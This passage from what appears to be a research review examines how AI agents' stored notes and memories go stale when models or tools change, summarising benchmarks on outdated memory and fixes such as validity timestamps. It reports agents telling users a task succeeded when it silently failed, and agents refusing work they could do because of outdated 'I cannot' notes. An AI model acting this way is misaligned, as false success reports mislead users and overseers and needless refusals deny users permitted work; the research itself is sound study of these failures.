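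Models usually did best with their own notes, but Qwen3-Coder did equally well with its own and Sonnet 5's, and Mistral Large did much better with Sonnet 5's. Mistral's score with its own notes includes its first attempts, before it had written any, but even on the fourth attempt it solved only 23 of the 97 tasks (24%). Llama had also done better with Qwen's notes than with its own. A model may well find its own notes slightly easier to use, but the quality of the notes seems to matter more.

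Tablan and colleagues cite *MemCollab* (2026), which found that a model given another model's notes could do worse than with no notes, because the notes mixed knowledge about the task with the habits of the model that wrote them.

### Facts about the world and facts about the agent

Kim and colleagues argue that the notes helped because they contained lessons about the software environment and good coding practice, which do not depend on a particular model. They had GPT-5 sort the cases in which notes turned a failure into a success by what had helped. The notes mostly supplied working routines, such as inspecting the code before editing it and testing the result before submitting it. Strategies for particular algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the gains.

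If this explanation is right, notes about the old model's limits should not help a new one. The invented notes below, from the insurance office, show how the two kinds differ.

| Model A's note | What determines whether it holds | When Model B takes over |
|---|---|---|
| "The north office sends scans." | The north office | Still true |
| "The document reader rejects files with passwords." | The tool | Still true |
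| "I miss clauses in contracts over 50 pages." | Model A's skill | May be false |
| "Split contracts over 50 pages before reading them." | Model A's skill, which the note leaves out | May be unnecessary |

(A new document reader could make the second note false, but that is a change of tools, which the next section covers.)

The last note is the hardest to recognise as a claim about the agent. It looks like advice about contracts, and a search for sentences containing "I" would miss it. Anthropic's resets were similar. They were a sensible way to run long jobs only because one model had a weakness, and nothing in the procedure itself showed this.

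*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence about such advice. Its system, Recuris, analyzed the failures of one mid-sized model and built a package to prevent them. The package combines written procedures with software that tracks unfinished goals and checks whether each action succeeded. The researchers then gave the package unchanged to three stronger models doing customer-service tasks for a simulated shop and airline.

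On the shop's tasks, Claude Opus 5 improved by 15.6 points and Gemini 3.7 Flash by only 4.8, although both started at about 73%. GPT-5.6 Sol started lower and gained 17.8 points. On the airline's tasks, the changes were +1.0 for Opus 5, −1.5 for Gemini and +7.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and only the last was clearly different from zero. Yu and colleagues conclude that how much a package of this kind helps depends on the receiving model's own failures. That fits the idea that advice written for one model's weaknesses helps a second model only if the second model shares them.

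The written procedures may have contributed little to these gains. In another test on the shop's tasks, the system succeeded 83.6% of the time with the procedures and 82.0% without them. The package also contained instructions for the models to check their work, rather than notes about what they couldn't do. Unnecessary checking did no measurable harm here, but a model that refused a task unnecessarily would fail it entirely.

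A note about a limit can influence the new model even after the note is no longer true. Qwen3-Max obeyed false notes about its permissions that researchers had written, so a model can follow a restriction it didn't write itself. Tan and colleagues found that their lessons about unanswerable questions often worked better with a different model than with a different set of questions. If this caution passes easily between models, unjustified caution about skills probably does too.

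No published experiment seems to have measured how a predecessor's notes about its own limits affect a new model. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with agents that keep notes while learning tasks such as building towers. One agent had written that its "place" action could not stack blocks reliably and that it should throw them instead. An otherwise identical copy, with this claim removed from its notes, built taller towers than the original agent. Both used the same model, so the experiment did not test how a new model would respond to the notes.

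A test of the missing case could use the same method. Researchers would let an older model collect notes, separate those about its limits from those about its surroundings, and give a newer model either kind, both or neither. They would need to group advice like the note about splitting contracts with the limits, even though it doesn't mention the agent. The newer model would also attempt every task without notes, including those the older model had concluded it couldn't do. Researchers could then count the tasks that the newer model completes without notes but declines, or does in a more roundabout way, after reading about the older model's limits.

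## What happens when an agent's tools change?

An agent's notes can become false while its model stays the same, because much of what an agent can do depends on its tools. Suppose the insurance office's harness had no document reader in March. Model A's note "I cannot read PDF files" was true then, but it became false when someone installed a reader. Removing a tool makes old notes overstate what the agent can do. Changing a tool often leaves the ability intact but makes the notes on how to use the tool incorrect, so an agent that follows them fails at something it could still do.

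Tools change often. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other software. Developers publish groups of tools as MCP "servers". *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the published versions of 515 of these servers. Between the first version and the latest, developers modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%. The researchers also tested remotely hosted servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%.

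A server that has stopped working returns an error, which alerts the agent, but other changes give no warning. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, point out that an MCP server can replace its tool definitions mid-session, while notes from earlier sessions stay the same. They also cite a test in which four of five commercial services ignored an unrecognised field and returned no error. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls this kind of change "schema drift" and warns that memory systems rarely track which version of a tool a stored procedure was written for. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (July 2026) still listed as untested how agents adapt to a changed tool when their memory describes the old one.

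### A calendar that renamed a field

Xu and colleagues tested this with a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each built in two versions that differed in one detail. In some pairs, a field had a new name or new permitted values. In others, a number kept its range but changed its meaning, so that priority 1 was the highest in one version and the lowest in the other. A request in the old form produced no error. The service ignored any field it did not recognise, applied the current meaning to any number and returned the same acknowledgement as for a correct request.

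Two groups of agents first completed a task, such as scheduling a meeting, and then received another of the same kind. For one group, the service stayed the same between the two tasks, so their experience was valid. For the other, the service switched to its other version, so their experience was outdated. A third group received only the second task. Every agent could search the current documentation and read back what the service had stored. Six models completed 12,624 runs, including the variations described below.

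In some runs the documentation gave the range of a number but not its meaning. Agents with experience had learned the meaning from the user's first request. The table gives the percentage of second tasks that succeeded.

| Documentation and type of change | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete; a number changed its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete; only the documentation listed the new fields or values | 100% | 100% | 26% |
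| Complete; the tool definition also listed them | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Complete; a number changed its meaning | 88% | 100% | 42% |

(These averages leave out the mail client. Its one change caused no failures, because agents with outdated experience always specified who should receive a reply.)

When the documentation was incomplete, agents without experience relied on convention. They were always right when January was month 1, and right 40% of the time when it was month 0. Agents with outdated experience used the old meaning on every first attempt, so they succeeded only when they corrected themselves. Nothing in the documentation could have warned them, and a careful person might have made the same mistake.

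The errors made with complete documentation are harder to excuse, because the agent could find the answer with one search or already had it in the prompt. In one run, an agent on DeepSeek-V4-Flash had scheduled an event and listed the participants in a field called "attendees", as the calendar required at the time. The field's name then changed to "guests". When the user asked for a 60-minute security review with Grace and Erin, the agent used "attendees" again, even though the tool definition in the prompt listed "guests". The calendar accepted the call, ignored the unknown field and stored an event with no participants, and the agent told the user that it had scheduled the event successfully. An agent on the same model that had not done the earlier task correctly used "guests".

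These results concern how to use a tool, and the model's general skill did not change between tasks. But whether an agent's claim about its abilities is true can depend on how it uses its tools. After the change, "I can invite people to meetings" was true of the agent without experience but false, in practice, of the agent that kept using the old field.

### Why the agents did not notice

Experience made agents much less likely to search the documentation before making a change. Every agent without experience searched it when only the documentation listed the fields, and 70% did when the meaning of a number had changed. Among agents with experience, never more than 6% did, whether their experience was valid or outdated.

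The agents also showed no sign of distinguishing valid experience from outdated experience. They referred to the earlier task in the text they wrote before acting in 24% of runs with valid experience and 25% of runs with outdated experience. One agent noticed that a field was missing from the current definition but used it anyway, writing, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." Xu and colleagues consider this consistent with experience-following, but they did not establish the cause.

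In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation and outdated experience, the agent finished by reporting that the task was done. With incomplete documentation, it did so in 405 of 438 failed runs. The agents had received an acknowledgement each time, so they had some basis for these false reports. But a harness that saves whatever appears to have worked would record the outdated call as another success, and the user would have to open the calendar to find the mistake.

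Repetition made the problem worse. Success with outdated experience fell from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten.

In those runs the earlier task was still in the context window. Xu and colleagues also tested memory that carries over to a new session. They changed the tasks so that the agent needed its memory, for example by asking it to invite "my review panel", whose members had been named in the earlier task. Without memory, agents succeeded at 3% to 10% of these tasks.

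| Where the agent kept its experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|
| In the same conversation | 100% | 47% |
| In a file of its own notes | 99% | 72% |
| In notes that the harness retrieved | 96% | 76% |
| In a script it had written, with notes | 91% | 61% |

Outdated memory was still far better than none here, because it contained the names of the panel. Erasing an agent's memory after every tool change would therefore do more harm than good on tasks like these. Notes did less harm than the full conversation. Agents with notes searched the documentation in 24% to 34% of runs, compared with 2% for agents with the full conversation, although the researchers did not test why.

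### What the remedies achieved

Xu and colleagues then tried to get agents with outdated experience to check whether it still held. The table gives success rates, with the average number of model calls per task in brackets. For comparison, an agent with valid experience needed about three calls.

| Remedy | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% (4.0) | 23% (4.8) |
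| Version number and update notice | 50% (3.9) | Not tested |
| System prompt: read the documentation first | 29% (4.0) | Not tested |
| User's request: read the documentation first | 99% (3.7) | 25% (5.1) |
| Current documentation attached to the request | 99% (2.9) | Not tested |
| Instruction to check the result | 91% (6.5) | 69% (10.6) |
| Service returns what it has stored | 79% (4.6) | Not tested |

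Announcing the change did little because agents rarely acted on the notice. They searched the documentation in 7% of runs with the notice, compared with 4% without it. The notice gave the date of the update and referred the agent to the documentation, but did not describe the change. It also appeared in the tool descriptions, and even the full documentation raised success to only 55% when placed there. Putting the same notice in the user's request would show whether its wording or its position caused the problem.

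Telling agents to read the documentation did harm when the instruction was in the system prompt. Agents followed it in 98% of first tasks but only 4% of second ones, apparently because they thought they already knew the answer. One wrote that it could search again but already knew the format "from the previous search". The instruction worked when it was next to the request, but only if the documentation contained the answer.

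Checking the result was the only remedy tested that helped substantially when the documentation was incomplete. Agents still used the old form first, but then read back the stored event or task, saw the error and tried again. This took 6.5 model calls with complete documentation, more than twice as many as an agent with valid experience needed, and 10.6 with incomplete documentation, more than three times as many. The researchers did not measure how many calls the instruction to check adds when the tools have not changed, which is the usual situation. It would probably add fewer, since the agent would have nothing to correct.

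A service can also make checking easier by returning what it has stored after each change. But in 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a record that showed the mistake and did not try again. The service could also reject unknown fields, which would turn some silent changes into errors, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

Agents also copied the habit of checking their work from their own history. When the researchers replaced the agent's first task with a hand-written example that ended by reading back the result, success with outdated experience rose from 46% to 88%. When the example left out that step, success was 58%. Studies that give agents invented histories may underestimate the problem of outdated experience if those histories include more checking than real agents do.

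### Would larger models do better?

The experiment shows what happens when a tool changes silently, but it did not measure how often this occurs. The researchers used small artificial services, changed one detail at a time, and designed each change to give the agent no warning. Real updates often change several things at once, and some cause errors that would alert the agent. The agents also ran in a simple loop, without the checks that some harnesses add.

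The results also depend on which models were tested. Several were the small, fast versions that developers sell alongside their flagships, and none was among the largest available. With incomplete documentation and outdated experience, Qwen3.8-Flash succeeded 93% of the time, GLM-5.3-Flash 40%, and the other four at most 2%. Without Qwen3.8-Flash, the average would be 9% instead of 23%. Qwen3.8-Flash had used the old meaning like the others, but it read back the result every time. Whether a stronger model would largely avoid the problem may depend on whether it does the same.

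*MCPEvol-Bench* tested larger models and found that changes to their tools lowered some models' scores more than others'. Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite the tools of 123 real MCP servers over five rounds, for example by adding a tool or changing a description. Agents then attempted 201 tasks with the original and rewritten tools, and another model scored their work from 1 to 10. GPT-5.4's score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell only from 7.15 to 6.77. Adding a tool lowered scores the most, by 0.96 points, while removing one lowered them by 0.13.

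These agents had never used the original tools, so outdated memory can't explain their lower scores. The rewritten tools may have been harder to use, or less suited to tasks that the researchers generated from the originals. In a further test, agents scored 4% to 12% lower on real older versions of 50 servers than on the current versions, which supports the second explanation.

In one of these tests, a memory module raised GPT-5.4's score on the fully rewritten servers from 6.24 to 6.71. Liu and colleagues tested the module only on those final versions, so the gain doesn't show whether memories of the earlier tools would help or mislead an agent.

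### Memories of earlier versions

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied this question directly in *The World Won't Stay Still*. Their system, ProEvolve, changes a simulated online shop in three steps. It first adds capabilities, such as paying in instalments, then adds shortcuts between existing data, and finally removes or disables some tools. At each step, agents worked with no memory, with transcripts of work on earlier versions, or with summaries of that work. The table gives the average success rate over the three changed versions, calculated from the researchers' figures.

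| Model | No memory | Transcripts | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.4% | 62.0% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.5% | 47.9% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.0% | 49.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 48.6% | 46.6% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.3% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

Only DeepSeek-V3.2 clearly gained, and only from summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost the most. Li and colleagues conclude that experience with earlier versions can become stale or misleading. The evidence for that is weak, however, because scores also differed on the original shop, where agents had no earlier version to remember. Qwen3-235B scored 58.8% there without memory and 41.1% in the summary condition, although the two conditions should have been equivalent. That gap suggests that chance or an unexplained difference in the setup could account for every difference in the table.

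Agents also struggled with disabled tools when they had no memory of them. After the last step, GPT-5 made 20.6 tool calls per task, compared with 8.1 in the original shop, and succeeded less often. Li and colleagues attribute this to repeated calls to tools that no longer worked. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) found that agents may also carry on when a tool is missing altogether. In 91 of 100 cases where an agent answered correctly without the tools the task required, it had answered directly and called none of them. The answers may have come from training data, since the tasks were public. An agent could therefore lose a tool and keep producing answers without ever recording the change.

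### When a new tool goes unused

If the office installs a document reader and the agent still refuses PDFs because of its old note, it makes the opposite mistake from the one in the calendar case. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly, although several have tested something similar.

Li and colleagues sorted the failures of Claude Opus 4.5 by cause. In one category, the agent told the user "I can't do that" when a suitable tool was available. These failures were more common when the agent had summaries of earlier versions, and the researchers suggest that the summaries gave it outdated beliefs about which tools existed. But the increase also appeared in the original shop, where no summary could have been out of date. After the shop gained new capabilities, Opus 4.5 succeeded more often with summaries (55.8%) than without memory (46.3%).

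Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) only added capabilities in *EvoHarnessBench*, and each new task required at least one of the new ones. They warn that experience with a smaller set of tools may misdirect an agent, and found that the benefits of such experience varied from stage to stage. They measured success rather than refusals, so their results don't distinguish an agent that believed a task was impossible from one that tried and failed. Adding tools also hurt agents with no memory, whose performance on tasks from earlier stages fell by 12.1%.

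Agents can overlook a useful tool even when they have no note advising against it. In *CodeCompass* (2026), a coding agent had a tool that mapped the links between files. It ignored the tool in 61% of cases, although it scored 99.4% when it used it. *ToolAnchor* (2026) gave three image tools to Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent trained to do research with text. The new tools accounted for about 8% of its calls, compared with 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 38% for a general-purpose Qwen model. *ToolAnchor* attributes this low use to habits from training. Because agents may neglect a tool with or without a false note about it, researchers would have to compare agents that have the note with agents that don't to measure its effect.

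An agent can also correct its own record of what it cannot do. In *Is this machine playing?*, one agent had recorded that a rock in its simulated world could not be placed. It later tried again from a greater height, succeeded and used the rock to climb higher. The note had been false from the start. The researchers had told the agent to be curious and given it 30 hours with no assigned task, so it had more reason to experiment than an office agent with a customer waiting.

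Reading back the result exposed the calendar agents' mistakes, but it can't help an agent that refuses a PDF, because that agent has no result to check.

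## Do agents notice that a stored statement is out of date?

Suppose an agent has an old note that it can't read PDFs, but its prompt describes a tool that reads them. The agent could notice the conflict before it refuses a PDF. Studies of whether agents notice such conflicts have used statements about users and their surroundings, such as where someone lives or which room a meeting is in. Their results apply to an agent's claims about its own abilities only by analogy.

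### Detecting, rejecting and acting

To cope with an outdated statement, an agent must detect that the statement is no longer true, reject requests that assume it is, and act on the new state when nobody mentions the change. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested these three abilities separately. The middle column of the table gives shortened versions of the paper's questions about a user who used to cycle to work, and the last column gives invented equivalents for the document agent.

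| Ability | Question about a user | Question about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the change | Does the user still commute by bike? | Can you read PDF files? |
| Rejecting the assumption | Since the user enjoys cycling to work, which scenic route would you recommend? | Since you can't read PDFs, which converter should I buy? |
| Acting on the new state | How should I get to the office tomorrow? | Can you summarise the attached file? |

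The benchmark has 1,200 questions, three for each of 400 scenarios. Language models wrote the scenarios and people reviewed them. In the cycling example, the user first mentions loving a daily 10-mile ride to the office. In a later session, the user complains that a leg cast has to stay on for at least six more weeks. The complaint doesn't mention cycling, so the model has to infer that the rides have stopped.

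Chao and colleagues turned each statement into a short conversation and placed the two among 48 unrelated ones to make a history of about 150,000 tokens. The model read the history afresh for each question. To pass all three questions, it had to recognise that the user probably no longer cycles to work, object to the request for a scenic route, and suggest a way to the office that suits someone with a leg in a cast. Another model graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human graders on 95.8% of a sample of 240.

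The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the systems, calculated from the researchers' figures. LightMem and CUPMEM are memory systems, and the other rows show models that read the history directly.

| System | Detecting | Rejecting | Acting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
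| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score of any model on its own, at 55.2%. It usually detected a change when asked about it, but it went along with most requests that assumed the old state. Deference to the user may partly explain this. The request comes after the conversation about the cast, so a model could take it to mean that the user is cycling again. Chao and colleagues tried to rule out that reading by dating the questions to times when the new state should still hold.

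In half the scenarios, the later message gives a new value for the same fact, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities in a new flat in Portland. In the other half, as with the cast, it changes a different fact that the old one depends on. Gemini detected 92% of the direct replacements but only 69% of the indirect changes. A claim about an agent's ability will usually go out of date indirectly. For example, someone installs a document reader or switches the model without telling the agent that it can now read PDFs.

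Models do much better when a user states the change outright. In *Supersede* (Patel, 2026), frontier models made no mistakes on invented histories with plain updates of the form "X is now Y". On 78 LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed, GPT-5.4 was right 92% of the time, compared with 22% for detecting changes in STALE. But Patel gave the model only about two relevant sessions per question, while the STALE histories had 50, so the gap may come from the longer histories as well as the less direct evidence.

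### Updated memory, unchanged behaviour

Sometimes an agent's notes don't keep an update. When Patel had GPT-5.4 answer the same questions from its own notes, limited to 300 characters, accuracy fell from 92% to 77%. In most of the errors that Patel describes, the notes had lost the relevant fact or kept its old value.

LightMem usually kept the new information but failed to use it. Its search returned the new statement for 77.5% of the detection and rejection questions, but even then, 56% of the detection answers and 99% of the rejection answers were wrong. When the new statement first arrived, LightMem looked up the three most closely related entries in its store, which included the old statement 60.5% of the time. But it classified only 3.3% of those old statements as needing an update, so both versions stayed in the store.

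Chao and colleagues traced a case in which a user had lived in Seattle and later set up utilities in Austin. The agent correctly answered that the user had moved to Austin when asked whether the user still lived in Seattle. But when asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, it supplied them. The memory search for that request ranked the old Seattle entry first and the best Austin entry tenth.

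CUPMEM, a prototype that Chao and colleagues built, tries to resolve conflicts between stored facts and new information before anyone asks a question. When new information arrives, the system looks for stored facts it might affect, including facts about other areas of the user's life. A model then decides whether each one is still valid, outdated, replaced or unknown. CUPMEM answers later questions only from facts that remain valid, and it blocks requests that assume outdated ones.

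With GPT-4o-mini as the model, CUPMEM raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. It helped least with acting on the new state, where it scored well below Gemini. CUPMEM relies on a fixed list of ten areas of a user's life, such as health and transport. This list suits the benchmark's everyday scenarios, but none of the areas is for facts about the agent.

Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, looked for outdated assumptions in the agent's answers instead of its memory. They had Claude Sonnet 5 answer the benchmark's questions from short extracts that a search had picked from each history. It scored 45% on detecting changes, 17% on rejecting outdated assumptions and 56% on acting on the new state. Some of the errors came from the search, which found both the old and the new statement in only 58% of cases.

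GPT-5.5 then listed the assumptions behind each answer and checked them against memory. It found the outdated assumption in 88% of cases for detection questions and in all cases for rejection questions, but in only 38% for questions that required acting on the new state. A plan for a weekend in Seattle depends on the user living there but doesn't say so, which means a check of its statements can miss the problem. Asking the model to reason step by step, or giving it examples, reduced the 38% to 13%.

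Sun and He therefore added a check in the opposite direction, which starts from the changed facts and tests whether the answer fits each current value. In the full system, a model also proposes pairs of old and new facts and quotes memory for each. Ordinary code confirms that the quotations exist and that the one for the new fact is later, and a model rewrites the answer if needed. The system raised Sonnet 5's overall score from 39.5% to 73.6%. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls, but without the paired facts, reached 69.2%, so most of the gain came from checking and rewriting in general.

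A checker can also catch more outdated facts by doubting everything. On test items in which nothing had changed, the system still rewrote 80% of the answers, mostly to add unnecessary questions for the user. A version that rewrote an answer only after finding an outdated fact changed 3% of them and still scored 72.3% on the benchmark. (*StaleBench* (2026) measures what fixes for outdated memory cost, a subject for the next section.)

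### When old and new facts appear together

An outdated statement can do harm even when the correct one is in the prompt. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) reports a success rate of 75.8% when the retrieved text contained no harmful outdated information, and 6.0% when it did. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), an agent with Mem0 was right 70.0% of the time when it retrieved only factual evidence, and 36.4% of the time when it also retrieved a memory that conflicted with that evidence. Asking the agent "Are you sure?" tended to reinforce answers based on misleading memories.

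These comparisons don't prove that the old statements caused the errors, because the two groups had different questions and some may have been harder. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, avoided this problem by giving a model each question twice. They used a benchmark of numbered statements in which a later statement replaces an earlier one on the same subject. One prompt contained the latest statement and three unrelated ones. The other had the outdated statement in place of one of the unrelated ones. They told the model that higher-numbered statements were newer.

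Qwen2.5 7B answered all 74 questions correctly without the outdated statement but only 44.6% with it. Qwen3 14B fell from 100% to 87.8%. All of the two models' 50 new errors were the outdated answer. When Qwen2.5 answered 100 questions from search results, raising the limit on retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens lowered its accuracy from 45% to 32%, although the newest statement was always present.

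The models may have preferred the old statements because those statements were true in the real world. For example, the benchmark first correctly lists Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and later replaces him with Thomas Kyd. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't separate the effect of an outdated statement from what the models learned in training. Using invented names in the test would remove this problem.

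Larger models also make mistakes on this benchmark when the history is long. With a history of 262,000 tokens, GPT-5-mini scored 78% on questions about a single fact and 28% on questions that combine several, according to *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026). Some of the expected answers don't follow from the rule that the newest statement wins, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean the model relied on an old fact.

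### How labels and dates affect trust

In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) studied which features of an old note make a model follow it. They tested four Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 300 scenarios. Each scenario had three possible actions, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

In half the scenarios, the agent needed a stored fact, such as the user's usual airline, and the prompt contained no other evidence about it. When the stored airline was out of date, the models still chose it 92% to 100% of the time. Hu and Ramachandran call this over-trust, but a model has little reason to choose differently when nothing indicates a change. When memory contained both the old and the new airline, the two smaller models chose the old one half the time, and the two larger models almost never did.

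The remaining scenarios are a better test of noticing, because the prompt also contained current evidence. For example, a calendar listed a meeting in Room B while an old note listed it in Room A. Without the note, every model chose the right room at least 98% of the time. Hu and Ramachandran then made the note look more and more believable, such as by giving it a newer date. The table shows how often each model followed the note.

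| Version of the old note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Slightly more believable | 48% | 43% | 9% | 2% |
| More believable | 43% | 45% | 83% | 94% |
| Most believable | 63% | 72% | 93% | 100% |

The larger models resisted the plain note, probably because they identified the calendar as newer. When the note had the newer date, the same reliance on recent information led them to the wrong room. In a separate test, the larger models read dates correctly. They also switched to the note as soon as its date was one day later than the calendar's, and a bigger gap made little difference. Smaller models read dates less accurately, so a newer date influenced them less. Hu and Ramachandran consider this explanation plausible but did not prove it, because the four models differ in more than size.

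Preferring the newer of two statements is usually sensible, but it failed here because the date made the note look newer than it was. A real memory system could produce such a date by accident. If a consolidation step rewrites a March note in October and gives it the new date, the old claim will look newer than evidence from September.

Hu and Ramachandran tried all 16 combinations of four changes to the note to separate the effect of each change. The table gives each change's average effect, in percentage points, on how often a model followed the note.

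| Change to the old note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the label that marks it as a note | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
| Dating it later than the current evidence | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Giving it an official-sounding source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| Placing it before the current evidence | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

Removing the label misled models of every size. Restoring it also stopped the sudden switch to a note with a newer date, so a clear label can protect against a bad date. The source mattered much less. Placing the note first misled the smallest model but made the two largest less likely to follow it. In a check with three Llama models, the two larger ones showed the same pattern for all four changes, but position had no clear effect on the smallest.

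The problem also occurs with documents. When the prompt presented the same wrong statement as a document instead of a memory, the three smaller Qwen models followed it more often, and the largest showed no clear difference.

### Adding metadata or settling the conflict first

Hu and Ramachandran also compared two ways of helping a model that has both an old and a current statement. They either labeled each statement with its source and date, or removed the old statement before the model read the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct actions.

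| What the model read | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both statements, unmarked | 49% | 43% | 37% | 41% |
| Both, with sources and dates | 79% | 72% | 90% | 95% |
| Only the current statement | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Sources and dates helped every model, but only the two larger ones reached 90%. Unsurprisingly, removing the old statement worked for all four, since it left no conflict to resolve. But something other than the model must first identify the outdated statement, which LightMem usually failed to do. Sources and dates don't require this step, but they have to be correct.

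Instructions were less reliable. Telling the models to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes made them follow the old note more often. Marking the current statement as authoritative helped the two larger models when the note had a slightly newer date, but barely helped the smaller ones.

### What stronger models can tell

A model with 8 billion weights is small by current standards, and nobody seems to have published the same test of labels and dates on a frontier model. A frontier model might rely on a misdated note as readily as the largest Qwen3 model did, or it might detect other signs of the note's age. The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 show that strong models can miss indirect changes, but don't show how these models respond to a false date.

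Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Knowing the Store*, tested whether newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could tell before searching a memory store that it held outdated information. One question was about what to expect on an upcoming trip to the Brazilian Carnival. In one version of the store the trip was still on, in another the user had cancelled it, and in a third there was never a trip. The model saw only a summary of the store, which listed its topics and the number of active, replaced, cancelled and expired records.

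When the summary named the topics of all records that were no longer active, Opus 5 identified the stores containing outdated information with an AUROC of 0.91. A simple program that compared the question with the topic names reached 0.88, and the difference could be due to chance. Stronger models had a larger advantage when the list was long. With 60 topic names, GPT-5.6 Sol beat the program by more than 0.1, but Opus 5 did not.

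The quality of the store's records also mattered. When the summary was based on what one memory system had actually recorded, Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the simple program's fell from 0.75 to 0.59. A summary can't show that a user cancelled a trip if the store never recorded the cancellation. Mullick and Tüzün tested only whether models recognised the problem, not whether they then gave better answers.

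### When the statement is about the agent

Users are less likely to correct an agent's claims about itself than facts about their own lives. Someone who moves house will probably mention it eventually, but seldom knows what the agent's notes contain. *ERRAND* (2026) describes a similar problem with the notes an agent receives at deployment, including notes about tools. The agent gets evidence about a note only if its work happens to involve what the note describes or if it makes a separate check. A false "I cannot" in the notes keeps the agent away from the work that would provide evidence against it.

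Users may even reinforce the claim. A customer who was refused once might write, "I know you can't open PDFs, so I've pasted the text below." Models in STALE were worst at questioning this kind of request.

Training also influences a model's beliefs about itself more than its beliefs about a particular user, because training data describe earlier AI systems but seldom that user. In the test by Poikarayil and colleagues, the outdated statements often agreed with what the models already believed. An outdated "I cannot" in a stored note may likewise agree with what the model learned in training, and the description of a new tool would then have to outweigh both. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that revising beliefs raises new difficulties when they are spread across memory, retrieved text, summaries and a model's weights.

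Claims about ability should be easier to correct in one respect, though, because the agent can test them itself. It can try to open a PDF, but it has to ask whether a user's leg has healed. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) studies a similar situation, in which an agent inherits notes about constraints and can check only some of them against their sources. A note reads the same whether or not a newer record has replaced its source, so the agent can't detect the change from the note alone and has to use one of its checks.

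There seems to be no published test of whether an agent notices that a stored claim about its own ability is out of date. Zhang and colleagues came close when they gave Qwen3-Max false notes, but those notes were about what the agent was allowed to do, not what it was able to do. Researchers could adapt the three kinds of question in STALE. For example, they could give an agent a note correctly saying that it can't read PDFs, then change its tools or model so that it can. They would then ask whether it can read PDFs, request help that assumes it can't, and send it a PDF. They would again need to compare agents with and without the note.

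## How can a self-description be kept current?

Agents often fail to notice that a stored statement is out of date, so several methods use the memory store, the harness or the people who run the agent to detect this instead. Researchers have measured how well some of these methods work, mostly on facts about people, companies and software settings. Much of the advice on claims about an agent's own abilities is based only on practical experience.

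### Dates and validity intervals

The date on a note usually shows when someone wrote it, which may be long after the fact became true. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, describe a commercial memory service that keeps the two apart. It stores facts as links in a graph and gives each link up to four timestamps:

- when the fact became true
- when it stopped being true
- when the system recorded it
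- when the system marked it as invalid

Suppose the insurance office installed its first PDF reader on 1 June, but the agent learned of it only on 7 October. The statement "There is no PDF reader" would have stopped being true on 1 June, and the system would have marked it as invalid on 7 October. Anyone reading the record could tell that the refusals between those dates were mistakes. If a consolidation step rewrote the statement in September, the new recording date would not make the fact look newer.

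In Zep, a language model compares each new fact with related facts in the graph. If two facts contradict each other and their date ranges overlap, Zep sets the older one to end when the newer one begins. It also links each fact to the messages it came from, and can show the agent the fact with its date range.

Rasmussen and colleagues, who work for the company that sells Zep, report that it beat MemGPT by 94.8% to 93.4% on a recall test. This compares whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the intervals. *StaleBench* tested Graphiti, the open-source engine inside Zep, more directly. Graphiti correctly marked the old fact as invalid in 157 of 179 cases, but its default search ignored the marks and ranked the current fact first for only 34.7% of questions. When the search put valid facts first, the figure rose to 83.3%.

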